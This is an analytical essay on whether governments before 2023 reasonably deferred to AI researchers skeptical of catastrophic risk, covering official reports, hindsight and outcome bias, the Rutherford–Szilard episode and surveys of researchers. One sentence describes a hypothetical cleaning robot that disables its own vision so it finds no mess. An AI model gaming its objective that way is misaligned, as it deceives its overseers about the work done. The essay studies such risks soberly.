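# Was it reasonable for governments to defer to skeptical AI researchers before 2023?

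## What governments said about advanced AI before 2023, and whom they relied on

Since the 1950s, some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have hoped to build a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability, and some people inside and outside the field have worried about what would happen if they succeeded. Governments took little interest in that worry until the mid-2010s, when neural networks (programs that learn from large numbers of examples) began to do well at tasks at which earlier methods had failed. Officials, legislators and advisory panels in the United States, Britain and the European Union then produced a first generation of reports on AI. Most of them gave little space to the possibility that very advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, and several cited AI researchers as their authority.

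In May 2023 a large group of prominent AI scientists signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and the earlier reports started to look complacent. Whether they were complacent depends partly on what anyone could have known at the time and partly on their contents, which are more varied, and in places odder, than the word "dismissal" suggests.

### Terms

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Obama White House's main report on the subject, gives serviceable definitions of narrow and general AI. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as steering a car or labeling photographs. General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Every working system in 2016 was narrow, including AlphaGo, a program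 that beat a champion at the board game Go that March but could only play Go.

Superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. The council described how some people expect it to arrive: a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, until the process escapes its makers' control in an "intelligence explosion". In a footnote, the council called this kind of growth far from certain and thought it also plausible that machine intelligence would keep rising gradually after passing the human level. That is mostly a doubt about speed, since gradual growth can also lead to superintelligence.

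Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss. The council described a world with humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The term excludes most of what people ordinarily fear from AI, such as lost jobs and racially biased sentencing software. These harms are serious, and the White House report discusses both at length, but a society can recover from them.

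The documents don't all define general AI in quite the same way. The council defined it by ability alone. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which the independent scientists of JASON wrote for the Pentagon, takes its definition partly from Wikipedia (a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can), but a page later equates general AI with the ability to set independent goals. A machine that could do the work of any engineer or lawyer but set no goals of its own would meet the council's definition and not the one based on goals. A panel's finding that nobody has built a machine with its own goals therefore doesn't quite establish how far off general AI is.

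### Three American reports

The earliest of the American reports, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came from Stanford University rather than a government. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published it in September 2016. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, led the panel of seventeen, who were mostly AI researchers, with a few scholars from fields such as law and economics. The panel counted governments among its intended readers.

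The study's standing committee had asked the panel how AI was likely to affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. The panelists looked at eight areas, from transport to entertainment, and left out military uses. They "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" because, they said, nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to in the near future. This was a modest claim, made in answer to a question about city life over the next fifteen years.

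Two pages later, in the overview, the panel made the much stronger claim that there was no race of superhuman robots "on the horizon or probably even possible". The claim that they were probably impossible had no time limit, and the panel gave no argument for it there. But the sentence begins by contrasting real AI with the movies, so the panelists may only have meant to tease Hollywood.

Two years later, Grosz and Stone (2018) explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. (Barbara Grosz, of Harvard, had chaired the standing committee.) The panel wanted a balanced and sober assessment by people at the heart of the technology. Grosz and Stone also admitted that haste had left the panel less diverse by field and geography than they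 would have liked, and they described general-purpose AI as something that "remains science fiction". Giving little weight to the more extreme positions was acceptable in a report on self-driving cars and elder care, but it makes the panel's agreement poor evidence of how many researchers held them.

The White House consulted far more widely. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops between May and July 2016, which more than 2,000 people attended in person, and collected 161 written responses from the public. One workshop, in Pittsburgh, covered safety and control. Several speakers there discussed a new technical paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose running example is a cleaning robot that might, for example, disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. Officials had therefore met people who worked on AI safety, and they reproduced the paper's list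 of problems at length.

They also had some contact with AI100, though it is hard to tell how much. Grosz and Stone believed that their report had helped shape the workshops and their results. The last workshop took place in July and AI100 appeared in September, so any influence on the workshops must have come through drafts or from the panelists in person. The council cited AI100 for the history of the field and as one of several attempts to forecast it, but not in the passage on superintelligence.

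That passage and the paragraph on general AI just before it fill about a page. The passage makes several claims, which the council vouched for in different ways.

The council wrote that the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" was that general AI would not arrive for at least decades, and its technology committee agreed. "Private-sector" probably means experts outside government, not just those in companies, because the council also refers to the "private-sector co-hosts" of its workshops, which were mainly universities and scientific associations. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote more firmly that machines with broad intelligence to match or exceed that of humans were "very unlikely" in the next 20 years.

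The council gave no source for this consensus, and its own footnote to the sentence undermines it. According to the footnote, expert opinion on the arrival date "ranges from 2030 to centuries from now". Since 2030 was fourteen years away, the experts did not agree on "at least decades" unless those with the earliest estimates are excluded. The rest of the footnote is about past over-optimism, which is a decent reason to discount early dates. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took forty years. Later in the report, though, the council cited a review which had found that technology forecasts more than ten years out were rarely better than coin-flips, and this counts just as much against confident late dates. On the same page it cited a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate for an even chance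 of general AI was 2040, which only just fits "at least decades".

The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It presented this as the technology committee's own assessment and did not appeal to experts to support it. The committee reasoned that the right policies for the near and medium term would be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. This is an argument about policy, so a survey of computer scientists could not settle whether it is a good one.

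The council then conceded that "prudence dictates some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, which people who quote the "little impact" line tend to leave out. It insisted, however, that this possibility should not be the main driver of AI policy. It favoured investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they bring, and it recommended that a subcommittee watch for milestones in AI and report regularly to senior officials.

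In this passage, the council gave a slanted account of who believed what. It traced the frightening scenario to science fiction and to "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders", but credited the reassuring one, in which AI systems serve as helpers and teammates, to "many researchers". A reader with no other information would conclude that the people who worried were science fiction writers and industry leaders, not researchers. The council did not put a probability on catastrophe here or write that experts thought it negligible.

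At least one scientist, Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, objected at once. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016), written that November, he criticized the council for comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the proper comparison was to the appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that people at the White House knew they were understating AI's impact and did so to avoid alarming the public. He had no evidence of this, and the simpler explanation is that they believed what they wrote.

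JASON went further than the White House or the Stanford panel. Its January 2017 report contains the bluntest dismissal in the American record, saying that to most computer scientists, claims that AI posed an existential threat "seem at best uninformed". This describes the profession's opinion of the danger itself, not of when it might arrive. JASON cited no survey or other source for it. The group said the dire predictions concerned general AI, a small research area in which it saw no sign of a revolution to match the one in narrow AI. It then quoted AI100's recent conclusion that there was no imminent threat, with emphasis added, and described the panel as "a consensus effort by a broad set of prominent AI researchers".

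AI100 is not enough to support JASON's conclusion. Its panel considered a period ending in 2030, but JASON used its finding to answer a worry that had no end date. The panel also said in its preface that it had excluded military applications, while JASON was advising the Department of Defense. Any consensus was among seventeen people about a text. JASON could not have known that those seventeen had chosen to give little weight to pessimists, because Grosz and Stone only explained this in 2018.

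JASON also had better information than its main text suggests. It introduced the worry through an open letter of January 2015, whose signers it described as "luminaries including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk", a physicist and an entrepreneur. The Pentagon's instructions to the group, reproduced in an appendix, attribute the same letter to "many leading AI researchers" as well as scientists from other disciplines. The appendix therefore shows that the concern had reached the profession, but it doesn't refute the claim about "most computer scientists", because those researchers had expressed concern about pitfalls in AI development, which is much milder than predicting extinction.

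Another appendix lists the seventeen people who briefed the group over three days in June and July 2016. Several were officials from the Pentagon and other federal research bodies. Others included Peter Norvig of Google and Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Two professors, Kenneth Forbus and John Laird, described their own routes to human-level AI. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author with Norvig of a popular AI textbook, spoke on "Prospects for General Intelligence". Russell had by then warned in print, with Hawking, against dismissing the danger. None of the seventeen talk titles mentions catastrophic risk, and JASON noted that the speakers had shaped its perspective but bore no responsibility for its findings. Still, the group had heard from Russell, an eminent and well-informed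 computer scientist, and its sentence about the profession does not account for his view.

The rest of the report is more careful. The Pentagon had asked for yes-or-no answers about progress towards general AI, and its instructions, which call for a "science base" for general machine intelligence, suggest it wanted to see progress. JASON replied that the necessary breakthroughs had generally not happened, and recommended only a modest programme in the area. This reply rebuffed enthusiasts as much as worriers. When asked whether anyone could verify that AI agents would do what their owners wanted, JASON answered that the methods were immature, and it warned that engineers had very little intuition for the ways neural networks fail.

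The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, made the reassurance stronger still in its summary. It wrote that sentient machines were far over the horizon and "may be permanently in the realm of fiction", wording that JASON hadn't used.

### Parliament, Brussels and later Washington

In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on 12 October, the same date as the White House report's covering letter. The MPs had opened their inquiry after the government, when asked, couldn't give them a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. They wrote that there was "continuing debate" about whether general AI was possible and when it might arrive. Immediately afterwards they quoted Hawking, two other physicists and Russell, who had written in 2014 that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction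 would be "potentially our worst mistake ever".

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took evidence from both camps but did not decide between them. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May lists a witness from AAAI and a written submission from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two similar organisations. Most of the committee's report is about jobs, skills, bias and research funding, and its main proposal was a standing commission on AI to work out principles and advise the government. In Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*, the acting chair, Tania Mathias, said that sector-wide regulation would be premature but that careful scrutiny had to begin at once. This cautious position on regulation does not depend on any claim about what experts believe.

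In April 2018, a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee focused on the technology of the day rather than on catastrophe from general AI. It proposed a code of five principles, including that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, whose members came from universities, companies and campaigning organisations, included a short passage on longer-term concerns in its ethics guidelines of April 2019. The group noted that some people counted general AI and superintelligence among these concerns, while many others thought such ideas unrealistic. Although experts were divided, quite possibly with the skeptics in the majority, the group recommended regular assessment because the impact could be high and the future course of the technology was uncertain.

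The US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in March 2021. The commissioners saw AI above all as a contest with China. They took some dangers very seriously, and wanted the government to affirm, for example, that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But concern about losing control of general AI did not drive their recommendations.

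The clearest break came from the UK government. Its *National AI Strategy* (2021) was published that September, more than a year before ChatGPT made AI a household subject. The strategy is mostly a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", but it also commits ministers to taking seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which means general AI whose aims conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. The Office for AI, a small unit in Whitehall, was to coordinate work across departments on assessing long-term risks, including a review of the government's own technical expertise. Ministers promised more precise and timely monitoring of progress in AI, and central government was to work with the national security agencies to consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.

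Congress took a smaller step in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats that could set back or end human civilisation, including emerging technologies, pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. It contains no judgment about how likely a catastrophe from AI is.

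### Agreement about dates and agreement about danger

Of all these bodies, only JASON presented the dismissal of catastrophic risk as the view of the profession. Even JASON wrote "most computer scientists", which means a majority, whereas a consensus ordinarily requires nearly all qualified judges to agree. The word "consensus" entered JASON's argument through AI100, where it described how a panel had worked. Governments have since made a similar mistake in the other direction. Fisher and Severini (2025) observe in *Making AI Inevitable* that political leaders have often deferred to AI experts about general AI, and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, treated the 2023 extinction statement as the uniform assessment of a deeply divided field.

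The Stanford panel gave its own opinion and didn't attribute it to AI researchers in general. Its claim about an imminent threat was about timing, but its aside about what was "probably even possible" went well beyond that. The Commons committee and the European group reported disagreement. The Lords and the National Security Commission mostly wrote about other things, which isn't the same as citing an expert who says the subject doesn't matter.

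The White House report, the most prominent of them, claimed a consensus only that general AI was at least decades away, and its footnote didn't fully support even that. The officials themselves judged that long-term concerns should have little impact on policy, and they didn't attribute that judgment to anyone else.

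## How to judge a past decision without hindsight

In 2016, White House officials wrote that fears about superintelligence should have little impact on policy. They didn't know that AI would advance very fast after 2022, or that many prominent researchers would warn of extinction. Readers in 2026 know both, and it is hard not to hold this against the old reports, so it helps to settle on a standard before judging them.

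### The standard

A decision is reasonable if it fits the evidence its makers had and any they would have found through an inquiry proportionate to the stakes. Without the requirement to inquire, people could make a decision reasonable by refusing to look for evidence against it. Suppose a revolver's owner tells a man that it is empty, and the man points it at a friend and pulls the trigger without checking the cylinder. His belief that the gun is empty fits everything he knows, but checking would take two seconds and his friend's life depends on it, so he acts unreasonably even if the gun is empty.

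Being reasonable is also different from being right. Someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers will probably survive. Even if he judges the odds correctly and survives, he was foolish to play, because he risked his life for little gain.

How much blame an official deserves is a separate question from whether the decision was reasonable. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, note that it often makes sense to punish people more severely when the consequences are worse. Outsiders rarely know what the culprit knew, so serious damage is a clue to serious negligence. Blame also depends on factors such as workload and orders. An overworked official who writes an unreasonable paragraph on a subject they weren't asked to cover may deserve very little blame.

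### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Psychologists have measured how badly people apply this kind of standard. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints experiments first published in 1975. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read how the event had ended, but each group was given a different ending, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

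In one version of Fischhoff's experiment, students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons. In all of them, students who had read of an outcome rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average, whether or not it had really happened. Those who believed the British had won also gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats. Hindsight can similarly affect how we interpret AlphaGo's victory at Go. In 2016 it could be seen as an early sign of general AI or as a very good board-game program, and anyone who knows what followed will find the first reading more natural.

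Trying to ignore the outcome didn't help much. Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, and another 94 to guess how students who hadn't known it answered. The average gap shrank only to 9.2 points in the first group and 8.7 in the second. Judging the officials of 2016 today is similar to the second task.

Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a success from 2021 and failures from 2024 and 2025. The successful study had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to set aside what they know. The bias is probably real, but the original figures are a poor guide to its size in any particular case.

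Outcome bias is a separate mistake that people make even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey told 20 American undergraduates about a man of 55 with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision on a scale from −3 to 3, giving it an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Near the end, the experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but those seven showed the bias anyway.

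That experiment had only 20 students, but Baron and Hershey found the effect again in further experiments, including one with simple gambles that had no hidden information. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reproduced it with 692 participants.

For AI, the two biases pull in opposite directions. Hindsight bias makes the recent progress look foreseeable, which makes the officials' decision look worse. Outcome bias makes it look better because no AI catastrophe has occurred, just as surviving Russian roulette makes playing it look less reckless. A skeptic who defends the decision in 2026 by pointing out that everyone is still alive is judging it by its outcome, as the students did with the physician's decision.

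If nobody knows what a decision-maker knew, the outcome can be fair evidence, and a disaster is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Baron and Hershey observe that governments seldom set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. Outcomes matter less in judging the American reports, because there is a good record of what their writers had read and whom they had heard.

### Three judgments and three dates

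An official who set general AI aside before 2023 might have believed that catastrophe was unlikely, that experts agreed it was unlikely, and that governments needed to do little about it. These beliefs are easy to confuse, but any of them can be sound when the others aren't. JASON may have been right about the danger and still wrong to describe most computer scientists' view of it to the Pentagon without citing a source. The European Commission's expert group noted that many people found superintelligence unrealistic, but still recommended regular assessment.

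The decision involved three questions that need different evidence. Whether catastrophe was unlikely depends on the arguments and on how fast AI was improving. Anyone could have checked whether experts agreed by asking enough of them, so a mistake about that is harder to excuse. Whether to do anything depends on the costs and the stakes as well as the probability, and computer scientists have no special authority on costs or stakes.

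The evidence changed over the period, so the decision needs a separate judgment at each of three dates, which cover the main changes: October 2016, when the White House and House of Commons reports appeared; mid-2020, when OpenAI had just introduced GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors; and the end of 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released. At each date, only evidence already published counts. Grosz and Stone's 2018 account of how the Stanford panel worked therefore counts against anyone who cited the panel uncritically in 2020, but not against JASON, which wrote before the account appeared. The 2023 extinction statement doesn't count at any of the three dates.

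This rule also limits what we can conclude from officials' duty to inquire. If nobody had put a certain question to AI researchers by 2016, it may be fair to criticize officials for not asking it, but we can't fairly assume the answer would have been alarming.

### Rutherford and Szilard

People who worry about AI often tell a story about Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933, he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms "was talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, was thinking about this remark on a walk when he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, these could strike two more atoms, and the reactions would multiply.

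In November 2016, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell used the story against AI skeptics in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They put the gap between the speech and the idea at less than 24 hours, and concluded that it may be unwise to claim that a powerful technology will never arrive. That timing is uncertain, because Szilard's own recollection, *England 1933*, written decades later, dates the walk no more precisely than the autumn of that year. The exact day matters little, since the first working chain reaction followed in December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, and the bomb in 1945.

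Rutherford was less wrong than the story suggests. The physics blog post Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) explains that he was discussing a machine that fires protons at atoms, which is a hopeless way to generate power. The workable method was fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, and nobody identified it until December 1938. Graham Farmelo, a biographer of physicists, described the discovery in a lecture as a bombshell that almost no one had expected.

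On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines the patent Szilard filed in 1934 and finds it a confused mess. Its main example relies on a particle made of two neutrons bound together, and Szilard had no evidence that any element would behave as he needed. Wellerstein thinks it would have been completely reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time.

British officials heard Szilard out before dismissing his idea. In September 1935 he went to Woolwich to explain it to the army's director of radiological research. The War Office (1935) wrote on 8 October that it had considered his ideas carefully and still saw no reason to keep the patent secret. This decision was reasonable, because the officials had let him make his case and the device as he then described it wouldn't have worked. The patent stayed secret until 1949 anyway, with almost no drawbacks or benefits. MIRI's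 *New report* (2015), which summarizes Katja Grace's case study for the institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

An official in 1933 with only Rutherford's opinion to go on should first have found out what that opinion was. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hope of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine. The Times had printed a more limited remark about a "very poor and inefficient" process. An official who relied on the Guardian's shorter version would have believed that physicists had settled the question, when Rutherford had ruled out one method and added a forecast.

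Talking to Rutherford in private would also have been worthwhile. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarizes, believes that Rutherford foresaw a dreadful weapon and deliberately played down the idea to delay it. This is a guess about motive, though Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared the release of atomic energy before people had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's public remark was useless as evidence of what he believed.

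A second opinion was easy to find. Frederick Lindemann, the professor of physics at Oxford, drafted popular science articles for Winston Churchill. In one of them, published around Christmas 1931, Churchill told a large readership that the energy was certainly there and that only "the match to set the bonfire alight" was lacking. Farmelo calls Rutherford's view the prevailing orthodoxy, so the official could fairly have reported that most physicists shared it, but not that all of them did. He would also have known from Churchill's article roughly what to watch for.

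The official should also have asked for a probability. In 1939, after the discovery of fission, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about Szilard's chain reaction, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, Rabi asked what he meant. Fermi said he meant a remote possibility and, when Rabi pressed him again, 10 percent, which is not far below the odds of dying at Russian roulette. How large a probability should prompt a government to act is a separate question, but an official who had heard only "Nuts!" wouldn't have known he needed to answer it.

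All this would have justified keeping a file and asking again whenever there was news, but not a bomb project in 1933 or restrictions on physics. News of fission came in January 1939, and opinion then changed very quickly. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only two people, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who had thought of the chain reaction in the previous six years. Once they heard about fission, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week. An official could reasonably have quoted Rutherford's moonshine remark in late 1938 but not in the spring of 1939, even though Rutherford, who died in 1937, had never withdrawn it.

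The clearest failure to inquire came later, in Washington. Ord writes that Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium programme, filed away an advanced British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists.

People tell the Rutherford story because he turned out to be wrong, so it can't show how often expert dismissals fail. They seldom tell stories about eminent physicists who rightly dismissed a bad idea. AI skeptics likewise chose their favourite example, Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction about chess, because it turned out to be wrong. To find out how often expert dismissals fail, someone would have to list a large number of them without knowing how they had turned out. The Rutherford case is enough to refute the rule that an official may stop looking once the leading expert has said no, but it doesn't support the idea that outsiders whom experts laugh at are usually right.

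### What time will tell

Oren Etzioni, the AI researcher whom Dafoe and Russell were criticizing, replied that they differed on many details "but time will tell". Later events can show whether forecasters were well calibrated, meaning that things they gave a 10% chance happened about one time in ten, but this requires many forecasts written down in advance. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Too many of the events they had thought extremely unlikely took place. When the researchers later asked them to recall their estimates, they remembered having done better than they had.

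AI researchers have made many predictions with specific dates, so we can check whether they tended to expect progress later than it came. If they did, that is a reason to trust their dates less in future. But earlier trust in them was unreasonable only if the pattern was already visible at the time.

A small probability of a single catastrophe is much harder to check. Fischhoff asks who could refute a claim that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s was zero, or that it was 98.6%. Since no such war happened, only an estimate of 100% is definitely wrong. Suppose that in 2016 someone thought the risk of an AI catastrophe within ten years was equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe was 95% on the higher estimate and 99.9% on the lower, so if the ten years passed safely, confidence in the higher estimate should fall from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.999), or about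 49%. A catastrophe would have raised it to 98%.

Ten uneventful years are an even weaker test of the people who were actually worried, because the best-known of them never claimed that superintelligence was imminent, as Dafoe and Russell point out. The rapid progress since 2022 doesn't prove that the danger was large either, since machines could arrive early and still be safe. Anyone who thinks officials put the risk too low in 2016 has to show it from the arguments and evidence available then.

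## What surveys of AI researchers showed, and whether they amounted to a consensus

JASON told the Pentagon what most computer scientists thought of the existential threat from AI, and the White House told the public what experts agreed on about general AI, but neither had run a poll. Others had surveyed researchers from 1972 onwards, and their surveys are the best evidence of what the profession believed, though all have flaws and a few are poor.

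### Consensus, majority, median and spread

Suppose eleven researchers each estimate the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 5%. In a second group of eleven, five say zero, one says 5% and five say 30%. The median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted from lowest to highest, is 5% in both groups, but only the first has a consensus. An official who heard only that "the experts say 5%" wouldn't know that five people in the second group saw no risk and five saw a large one.

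The mean, or ordinary average, is 5% in the first group and 14% in the second. This hints at the difference, because a few high answers pull the mean up. But whether a group agrees depends on the spread, meaning how far apart the individual answers are. If seven of the eleven had said zero, the group would have had a majority but still no consensus.

A respondent who gives the median answer, a 5% chance of catastrophe, thinks a catastrophe very probably won't happen. Most of the surveys also asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would someday exist. HLMI means machines that match or beat human workers, though each survey defines it slightly differently. A researcher who gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, puts the overall risk at 4%. The assumption makes little difference for most respondents, but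 a large one for anyone who thinks HLMI is impossible.

### What researchers had told pollsters by October 2016

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and he published the results in Nature in February 1973. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The most common answer on when such machines would arrive was more than 50 years. So this small part of the profession was already divided over the danger, even though it thought the technology was a long way off.

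For a long time afterwards, most surveyed researchers agreed with the skeptics about timing. At a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said never and another 41% said more than 50 years. The White House could have cited this vote as an example of near-agreement among experts on "at least decades".

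The most important survey in 2016 was by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the worry about AI famous. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies. Two of the groups had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organized or hosted, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on artificial general intelligence. The third was a Greek professional association of AI researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in the field, of whom 29 replied.

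Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents when it would arrive and had them divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, people from the general AI conference gave existential catastrophe 24%, those from the philosophy conference 18%, the most-cited authors 8%, and the Greek researchers 6%.

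The average across all respondents was 18%, but this figure deserves little weight because the two conferences supplied 115 of the 170 answers. The abstract's figure of about one in three deserves even less, because it adds "on balance bad" to "extremely bad", and an outcome can be bad on balance without being a catastrophe. The same sum for the most-cited authors is 21%.

Even the 8% needs careful interpretation because it is a mean. If three of the 29 respondents had answered 75% and the rest zero, the mean would have been nearly the same. Müller and Bostrom didn't report medians for this question, but they posted the raw data online, so an official could easily have calculated the spread.

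The White House's National Science and Technology Council cited this survey's median date of 2040 in its report but left out the answers about harm, even on the page about superintelligence, where readers most needed them. There, the council attributed the frightening scenario to science fiction and industry leaders. Yet 29 of the world's most-cited AI authors had, on average, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8% in the survey. Quoting that figure wouldn't have obliged anyone to believe it, but it would have made it hard for the council to describe who was worried the way it did.

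The dates were also less reassuring than the council made them sound. The median most-cited author gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, eight years after the White House report, and a 50% chance by 2050. Someone with those beliefs might well tell an official that general AI was decades away, but the phrase "not for at least decades" leaves out the 10% chance that it would arrive much sooner.

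Officials elsewhere could have learned of the survey in 2014, which weakens their excuse for missing it. A short version of the paper appeared that year, and in December the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) gave general readers the main results for the most-cited scientists, including their view that HLMI would probably come this century and that nobody could say when.

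### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

On 20 September 2016, three weeks before the White House report, Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review to correct the impression Bostrom had made. Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI and had served on the Stanford panel that produced the AI100 report. The magazine has run the article under two headlines. One was that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, and the other was that most experts thought it was less of a threat than readers might think.

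His evidence was a one-question survey, described in *Etzioni 2016 survey* by AI Impacts, a research group that collects and runs forecasts about AI. In March 2016, the AAAI sent the survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers honored for many years of contributions. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

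Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of these experts saw a threat. But he hadn't asked them whether they saw one. His conclusion relied on his own assumption that a danger more than 25 years away isn't a threat.

Stuart Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni's reasoning therefore implied that Russell, perhaps the best-known AI researcher to warn about superintelligence, didn't believe in the danger. Dafoe and Russell pointed this out in their reply that November, and compared Etzioni's logic to ignoring climate change because the worst of it is decades away. They also noted that Bostrom himself thought the dates in his survey were, if anything, too early.

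Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point but careless on two smaller ones. They wrote that Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. He couldn't, because a fellow who thought it merely likely had no better option than to pick a date. They also reported that more than half of the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey saw a "substantial" chance, at least 15%, of a bad or extremely bad outcome. This shows that the worry in that group didn't all come from a handful of alarmists. But the figure again combines disappointment with extinction, and "more than half" of 29 may be as few as 15 people.

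In his response, dated 2 November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed their agreement that claims about risk should rest on data, and maintained that his article had offered some. He didn't explain how a question about dates could support a conclusion about danger. He also credited the White House report with helping to calm the media's misrepresentation of Bostrom's work, though that report had left out the survey's findings on harm.

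Etzioni's own position was milder than his headline. He told Inverse, an online magazine, that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI when looking 50, 100 or more years ahead, but he objected to the claim that it was urgent. An official who had called Etzioni, the most prominent skeptic of that autumn, would have learned that he thought the concern legitimate over the long run, which differs from what JASON wrote four months later.

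The survey is decent evidence that researchers were close to a consensus on timing, since more than nine in ten eminent researchers thought superintelligence was either more than 25 years away or impossible. But the answer categories hide how likely researchers thought earlier dates were. Someone who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have ticked "more than 25 years". In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) complained that the question was ambiguous and the answers too coarse to support many conclusions, though he was himself skeptical of early dates.

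### The surveys published between 2017 and 2022

A much better survey was already complete when Etzioni was writing. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues wrote to every researcher they could reach who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reported the results, too late for the White House or JASON to use.

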